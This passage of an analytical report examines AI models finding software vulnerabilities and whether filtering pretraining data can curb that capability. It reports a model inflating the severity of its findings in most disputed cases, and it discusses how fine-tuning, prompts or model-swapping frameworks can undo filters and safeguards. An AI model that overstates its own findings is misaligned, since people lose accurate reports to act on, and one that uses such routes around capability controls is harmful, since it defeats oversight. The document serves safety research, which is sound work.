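The model did much worse at judging how serious its findings were. By the time Echo compiled its figures, 27 of the published findings had CVE numbers. The table compares the model's ratings with those from independent scoring and the maintainers:

| Severity | Mythos Preview's rating | Rating after review |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
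| Low | 0 | 2 |

The two ratings differed for 14 of the 27, and the model's was too high in 13 of those. If the model were equally likely to rate too high or too low, it would be too high in at least 13 of 14 about 0.1% of the time. Elektroniktidningen reports that reviewers lowered 88% of the model's critical ratings, which matches seven out of eight and may come from the same small group.

The larger sample shows the same tendency. Of the 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, about 90% were real and 62.4% kept a high or critical rating. Anthropic forecast that about 3,900 such vulnerabilities would remain after review. That is close to 62.4% of all 6,202, so Anthropic seems to assume that the unchecked findings will be confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones.

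Anthropic had earlier reported that its contractors' severity ratings agreed with the model's in 89% of 198 cases. For the 27 CVEs, agreement was 48%. This may be because the contractors judged the bugs from much the same information as the model, while maintainers know how people run the software.

Two examples fit that explanation. The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which manages long-running workflows, as critical because an attacker could control workflows in other users' namespaces (separate areas of the same system). Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would need a privileged internal credential and could reach only workflows they knew about. The model also rated a flaw in MinIO, a storage system, as critical, although exploiting it required the cluster's root credential and gave only read access. An outside security firm rated that flaw high,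 and MinIO settled on medium.

Both judgments were missing information about who holds which credentials, which a sanitizer couldn't have supplied. A scaffold can supply some of it, and Cloudflare tries to do this by requiring agents to name the attacker and the boundary the attacker crosses.

### Writing down the rule

Software can detect a logic bug if someone states precisely the rule the program should follow. In **property-based testing**, for example, a programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to try to violate it. For a compression program, the property might be that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original.

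Anthropic built an agent that writes such tests with Hypothesis, a Python testing library, and found hundreds of potential bugs in popular packages such as NumPy and Pandas. Its researchers think the method suits many of the logic bugs that cause security vulnerabilities. They reviewed each bug carefully before reporting it, because a failed test proves that the program broke the stated property, but the model may have misunderstood what the program is supposed to do.

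CODE-AUGUR applies a similar idea, using assertions to catch bugs that an agent has missed, as in the Little CMS case, which *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* also describes.

### The proof checker as an oracle

A **proof assistant** is a stricter check. It accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used one called Rocq to check proofs that Claude had written about 123 open-source libraries. The work has four steps, as far as the published accounts describe it:

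1. Claude takes an existing fuzz test and turns it into a formal specification, an exact statement of what the program must do.
2. It writes a proof that the compiled program meets the specification.
3. Rocq accepts or rejects the proof.
4. If the work exposes a bug, Claude can repair the code and write a new proof for the repaired version.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no fuzzer could try them all. Unlike a clean fuzzing run, the proofs can therefore show that code is safe in this sense.

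All of the libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports, so fuzzers had already searched them. Even so, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The Ukrainian news report РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several:

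- a counter in decompression code that could fall below its minimum and cause a write outside the allowed memory
- a fault in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and over 2 GB of memory
- a read outside the allowed range that depended on the order of operations on files
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML
- a logic bug that got around a restriction on loading files

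Fuzzing can miss bugs like the one in the image decoder because fuzzers depend on running a program thousands of times a second, which is impossible with 64 MB inputs.

Both the model and the checker contributed here. Typical proofs run to about 600,000 lines, and until recently this kind of work took experts years. But Claude's mistakes in a proof wouldn't mislead anyone, because Rocq would reject the proof. A stuck proof doesn't establish that there is a bug, since the model may not have found the right argument, but it presumably leads the model to recheck code it would otherwise have accepted.

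A proof guarantees only what its specification states. Metz, in *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?*, notes that someone must first define how an application should behave. Anthropic and Theorem could skip much of this work because people had already written the fuzz tests. Most of what they proved is also universal in Hellerstein's sense. The proofs cover a program-specific rule only if an assertion states it, so a voting program could pass and still let someone vote twice. They apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design, in a simplified model of Linux.

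Amazon makes a stronger claim for formal tools. In iTnews' *AWS unveils new software bug finder*, the company says its Project C2, which relies on mathematical logic, finds bugs that language models don't. Amazon credits C2 with about 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, but that total doesn't show how many a model would have found. Developers still describe in a sentence or two the kind of bug C2 should look for.

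### Which steps still need an outside check

The predicted collapse seems to affect confirming bugs much more than finding them. Without a sanitizer or fuzzer, a strong model can still read code, infer an unwritten rule and notice that a program breaks it. It does need a scaffold that lets it explore the code, and nobody has shown that cheap models can find bugs this way.

Confirming a bug requires evidence beyond the model's own report. For memory errors, a sanitizer provides this easily. For violations of a program's own rules, a test or proof checker can provide it once the rules are stated precisely, but only the people responsible for the software can say whether the rules are right. At Intuit, which makes accounting software, teams can give their policies and authorization rules to NightFalcon, a system built with OpenAI, and separate agents then challenge the more serious findings.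 Intuit reports that 87% of the findings were real vulnerabilities that it fixed. That rate is close to the Mythos Preview figure, without relying on crashes, but Intuit measured it on its own software, and it doesn't account for missed bugs.

Even when a crash has proved that a bug exists, judging its severity requires an outside check. The model couldn't have learned who holds MinIO's root credential by reading the code more carefully.

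## What this means for filtering training data

If the weights hold the ability to find bugs, a developer might weaken that ability by changing what the model learns from. **Pretraining data filtering** removes chosen kinds of text before training starts, so that the model doesn't acquire a capability. Researchers have tried it mostly on biology and medicine. A filter would reduce bug finding only if three conditions hold:

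1. The weights carry the skill. If a fuzzer or a scaffold does most of the work, weakening the model changes little.
2. The developer can separate the text that taught the skill from ordinary programming text. Otherwise the filter also damages the model as a programmer.
3. The scaffold can't supply the missing knowledge at run time, through prompts, manuals or tool output.

### Which condition fails under each view

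| View | Do the weights carry the skill? | Can a filter separate the text? | Is the scaffold unable to resupply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system does most of the work | Only basic code reading | Yes, for descriptions of attacks | No |
| The model does most of the work | Yes | Probably not | Mostly yes |
| Models and tools need each other | In part | In part | In part |

A filter needs a "yes" in every column, and neither extreme view provides that.

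On Fort's view, the weights need to supply little more than the ability to follow code, and people write the expert knowledge into the scaffold. Even if a developer filtered out every description of a particular attack, a consultant like Mandiant's could spend an afternoon writing a rule that puts it back, since a scaffold works largely by adding information to the prompt. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a paper about the risk of governments using filters to suppress information, makes the general point that a model can't produce information absent from its pretraining unless later training or the prompt provides it.

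If Anthropic and Sanfilippo are right, the skill is in the weights and a scaffold adds little, which favours filtering. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's bug finding to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, no distinct body of security text accounts for the skill, and a developer could remove it only by making the model a worse programmer. This explanation is untested. If security articles and bug reports in the training data turned out to matter a lot, the view that the skill is mostly in the weights would become the strongest argument for filtering.

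The hybrid position leaves more room for filtering to have a partial effect. Plain fuzzing found 34 of the 63 bugs planted in the AI Cyber Challenge, and no filter can change that number. Most of the other bugs that the finalists found probably did depend on a model, but the model used ordinary programming skills to read a code change, work out a file format and write a Python script.

### Four kinds of knowledge

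Bug finding draws on several kinds of knowledge, and a filter would affect each differently.

| Knowledge | Where a model meets it in training | What can replace it at run time | What a filter would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Public source code, programming courses, question-and-answer sites | Very little, though test feedback helps | Nothing, unless it removed code in general |
| Operating tools | Manuals, public fuzzing harnesses, bug trackers | Manuals, compiler errors, the tools' own reports | Test code and crash reports that also teach debugging |
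| Bug classes | Advisories, textbooks, write-ups of old bugs | Prompts and written rules | Most explicit security writing |
| The target | Its source code, documentation and past advisories | The source code, which the agent opens | Past advisories, but nothing about undiscovered bugs |

The ability to read code is the hardest of these to filter out or replace. To find the CGIF overflow, Opus 4.6 had to understand how LZW compression fills and resets its table. That knowledge comes from books and articles on compression, which no security filter would flag. A prompt can't teach a model to follow 3,000 lines of C, although feedback from running the program partly makes up for weak code reading. In Shi and colleagues' test, feedback helped the weakest models most, but none of them matched the best model working from source code alone.

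Tool knowledge is much easier to replace. A short manual with an example fuzzing harness fits in a prompt. If the model's first attempt doesn't compile, the compiler's error message helps it correct the mistake, and AddressSanitizer's reports are detailed enough to follow without special training. A filter aimed at this knowledge would remove a lot of ordinary testing material and probably have little effect on a model that can read the manual.

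Bug classes are where a filter could remove the most knowledge, but also where a scaffold could restore the most. Galea Curmi and Wilde's detailed prompt more than doubled the number of flaws that GLM-5.1 found but helped GPT-5.5 only slightly. One explanation is that GPT-5.5's weights already contained most of the information in the prompt. If so, filtering might make a model like GPT-5.5 more like GLM-5.1, and a detailed prompt could then recover much of the lost ability.

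A rule only tells the model what to look for, though. Heelan told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs, but it found his example in only 8 of 100 runs. If models learn to recognise such bugs from hundreds of worked examples in training, a one-sentence definition in a prompt won't fully replace those examples. Park and Yun's system gives the model a complete old bug to work from, which is probably a better substitute.

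Knowledge of the target matters least for finding new bugs, because the agent can read the current source code. It can also read the history of changes, as Opus 4.6 did with GhostScript. Filtering old advisories out of the training data would mainly remove knowledge of bugs that are already public. Testing a filter on a benchmark of known bugs could therefore overstate its effect on the discovery of new ones, because the score would fall partly from the loss of memorized answers.

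### The biology experiment

The most relevant full test of filtering is about biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. Their filter had three steps:

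1. A language model went through 24,453 documents on the subject and listed their key terms.
2. A program searched the training text for these terms. About 92% of documents passed.
3. A small classifier judged the remaining documents and discarded the ones it considered dangerous.

The researchers preferred to remove too much data rather than too little. For the main phase of training, they skipped the classifier for both filtered models and removed every document that the keywords had flagged, 8.4% of the total. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training did.

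The test questions covered biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the harder version, in which the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. But they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. Anyone can do this to a model whose weights are public. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still resisted relearning the knowledge after about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also weakened the earlier safeguards but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

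O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small attack in absolute terms. It took 17 hours on two graphics processors, or about $100 of computing at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. They expect good training text to be the main obstacle, and note that the biology data and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make.

That obstacle is much smaller in security, where most of the text is public. *RedSage* (2026), a project to build a language model for security work, used a classifier to pull cybersecurity text out of a large web collection and trained on it. The final set had about 13 million documents and 11.7 billion tokens. If 30% of that was the general text the project mixed in, the rest was still about 27 times the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. Nobody has shown that training on this much text would undo a security filter, but collecting it would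 not be hard.

Another experiment in *Deep Ignorance* is more relevant to scaffolds. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. Circuit breaking, a different safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, did prevent the model from using the abstracts. But no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Circuit breaking would also be awkward for security, because a model that can't process an advisory in its prompt can't help a defender respond to it.

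The test was easy because the abstracts contained the answers. For a bug that nobody has found, a prompt can only describe the type of bug, not its location, and the model must still apply that description to unfamiliar code. The experiment therefore shows that a scaffold can restore missing facts, but it doesn't show whether a scaffold can restore a missing skill.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Descriptions of bug classes fit the first group fairly well. Code reading fits neither, since a model can learn it from any of the code it trains on.

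### Filtering tests on security text

The nearest experiment on cybersecurity is in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). To let one model offer different abilities to different users, they added small modules to the network and trained each mainly on one sensitive subject. Switching off a module roughly imitates filtering that subject out of the training data. They compared this with real filtering for virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp.

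The cybersecurity text was about 40 million tokens of research papers. The main training set had 16 billion tokens, including general web text, other papers and ordinary code. The models were tiny by current standards, with 800 million parameters. Roland and colleagues measured how well each model predicted unseen text on a subject and converted the result into a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model does halfway through its training. Switching off a module removed about as much ability as filtering did. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size, while the gap on everything else stayed small.

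This is encouraging for filtering, but predicting the next word of a security paper is very different from finding a bug. The main training set also kept ordinary code, which presumably included bug fixes and fuzzing harnesses. The Lisp example shows that a developer can isolate a programming skill, but Lisp files are unusually easy to identify. Code that teaches a model to notice a missing bounds check is harder to pick out because nothing labels it.

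Roland and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could restore the removed subjects, but they used only about half a million tokens. They expect that much more text would partly restore the subjects, even in filtered models.

Other filtering work from 2026 uses medicine or proteins in place of dangerous knowledge:

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. In their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing.
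- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that actively push the model away from medical knowledge. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.
- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) trains models of several sizes on protein data with different amounts removed, then measures how much computing it takes to recover the lost ability.

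Token-level filtering might suit security better than the keyword method, because security advice often takes up one paragraph of a programming tutorial or one line of a commit message. Rathi and Radford's result is also evidence that larger models don't simply infer the missing subject from the rest of their training data, at least in medicine. Filtering may work less well for security, because a model might deduce many bug classes from knowing how memory works, whereas it can't easily deduce the symptoms of a disease from unrelated text.

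None of these experiments measures vulnerability discovery.

Lee, Han and Yun (*Mark, Don't Erase*, 2026) argue against removing hazardous knowledge at all. They write that filtering destroys material with legitimate uses and forces the developer to retrain the model whenever the definition of "hazardous" changes. They instead put a special marker before hazardous sentences in further training, then teach the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and refuse when it's absent. In a 14-billion-parameter model, this cut correct answers to hazardous biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the average score on benign tests fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%.

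The method also beat refusal training and attempts to remove knowledge after pretraining on cybersecurity, but this doesn't show that marking beats filtering. Marking protects only models that the developer runs on its own servers. Someone who has the weights could restore the marker or train the refusals away, and filtering is meant to protect against people with that access.

### What developers have done

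Anthropic has experimented with filtering training data and with reducing cyber skill, but it hasn't published a test of the two together. In 2025 it used a classifier to remove potentially harmful information from pretraining data and trained new models on the rest. It reported that these models had less harmful knowledge and no other loss of ability.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training (*Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*). The announcement doesn't describe the method, which may not have involved filtering, or its effect. Anthropic evidently didn't rely on the training changes alone, because the model also came with software that detects and blocks high-risk requests (Help Net Security, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*).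 The next version, Opus 4.8, did somewhat better on most of the cyber tests that Anthropic ran without safeguards. Anthropic may have dropped the effort, or general progress may have outweighed it.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a more informative case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company didn't specifically train the model for cyber tasks and that any cyber skill probably comes from general improvements. Anthropic explains Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skill the same way. Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at identifying vulnerabilities but far behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*) attributes Opus 5's weakness in attack partly to "avoiding relevant training".

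If that's right, leaving out cyber training holds back exploitation more than discovery, which fits the idea that discovery depends on general programming ability. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in other ways, and the gap isn't confined to exploitation. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests, including one based on OSS-Fuzz. Omitting specialised training also differs from filtering the training data. Anthropic says it cleans and classifies its pretraining data but doesn't say it removed security text from Opus 5's, so the model was probably trained on plenty of it.

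Other companies have disclosed even less. EleutherAI's 2025 blog post about the biology study, *Deep Ignorance*, noted that some developers report filtering for safety but that none describes its method, how much data it removed or how this affected the model.

### The case for filtering, and who would feel it

Supporters argue that filtering makes misuse harder, though not impossible, withstands fine-tuning better than any safeguard developers add later, and limits people who have only the model. In EleutherAI's words, even a jailbroken model is "unlikely to be helpful if it is entirely ignorant of dangerous knowledge". Filtering matters most for models with public weights, because the developer can't monitor their users, recall copies, or block requests with classifiers as it can on its own servers.

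In security, a filter could well make the model less useful to unaided users, who paste code into a chat window and don't know what to ask for. Mandiant's consultants and skilled attackers could write the missing rules themselves. The gap between novices and experts is narrowing, however, because open-source scaffolds such as DeepSec and IronCurtain let novices use some expert methods without knowing what a use-after-free is.

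How much filtering affects people who use scaffolds depends on how the model and the scaffold interact. Suppose filtering turned the strong model in the earlier invented two-by-two example into the weak one. Users without a scaffold would find 2 bugs instead of 10, a loss of 80%, and users with one would find 6 instead of 24, a loss of 75%. The percentages are similar, but scaffold users would lose more than twice as many bugs (18 versus 8).

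If the model and scaffold substitute for each other, weakening the model matters most when the scaffold is poor. When GLM-5.1 replaced GPT-5.5 in Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, the drop in flaws found was more than three times as large with the short prompt as with the detailed one. A filter with this effect would mostly hurt unaided users, as its supporters intend, but a good prompt would recover much of the loss.

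The pattern probably depends on what the filter removes. Prompts can restore descriptions of bug classes, so filtering them out should produce the substitution pattern. If the filter damaged the model's ability to read code, a scaffold couldn't make up for it as easily, and the people with the best systems could lose the most.

Many of those people are defenders. Cloudflare scans its own code, Mandiant scans its clients', and the contest finalists used models to write patches as well as to find bugs. A programming assistant trained without any text about injection attacks might also write more code that is vulnerable to them. Criminals and governments could switch to a model trained on unfiltered data, but companies that must use approved products might not be able to.

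In a discussion on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien wrote that he wanted to explore how well a filter could remove offensive cyber knowledge without harming other software engineering skills. Another participant doubted that developers would accept such a filter, because coding ability is one of the main economic reasons for building these models.

Blocking requests also harms defenders. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said its cautious safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests, CyberScoop reported. But a developer can adjust safeguards after launch or relax them for particular users. Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that anyone can use it to search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers use more often. Filtering pretraining data can't block one kind of search and allow the other, because both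 rely on much the same knowledge. Changing the filter also means training the model again.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer filters the training data and gives trusted users access to a database of the removed material. For security, that database could resemble Mandiant's collection of rules. The compromise only works if untrusted users can't obtain similar rules, but most descriptions of bug classes are public.

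### The contest systems are public

Filtering training data changes only the model, and the rest of a bug-finding system is already available. All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge released their code after the contest, but at first it was hard for others to use. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the seven systems more than half a year later and found them largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Each depended on the contest's cloud set-up, which had closed, and nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent. Atlantis, the winner, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage.

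OSS-CRS is a framework that runs such systems on an ordinary machine. Chin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Atlantis, moved Atlantis's three bug-finding modules into the framework. This took about one to four person-days per module, and the main search methods stayed almost unchanged. They ran the modules on eight open-source projects, allowing each up to 24 hours, 16 processor cores and $50 of model use. The modules found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. When Chin and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed another and not yet responded to the other six.

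If each project had one run, the model use cost at most $400, or $40 for each of the 10 bugs. The models were "a mix of Claude and GPT-4o", and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so at least part of the work didn't need a recent model. Chin and colleagues didn't run the modules without models, so some of the bugs may have needed only the fuzzers.

The framework also makes it easy to avoid a filtered model. A system built on OSS-CRS refers to a model by a general name, and the user chooses the actual model in a settings file. It can be any company's model or one running on the user's own computer. If one developer filtered its next model, a user could switch to another without changing the bug-finding code.

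OSS-CRS still needs someone to write a fuzzing harness for any project that doesn't have one. But more than 1,000 projects in OSS-Fuzz already have one, and the framework includes a plain libFuzzer system that searches them without a language model.
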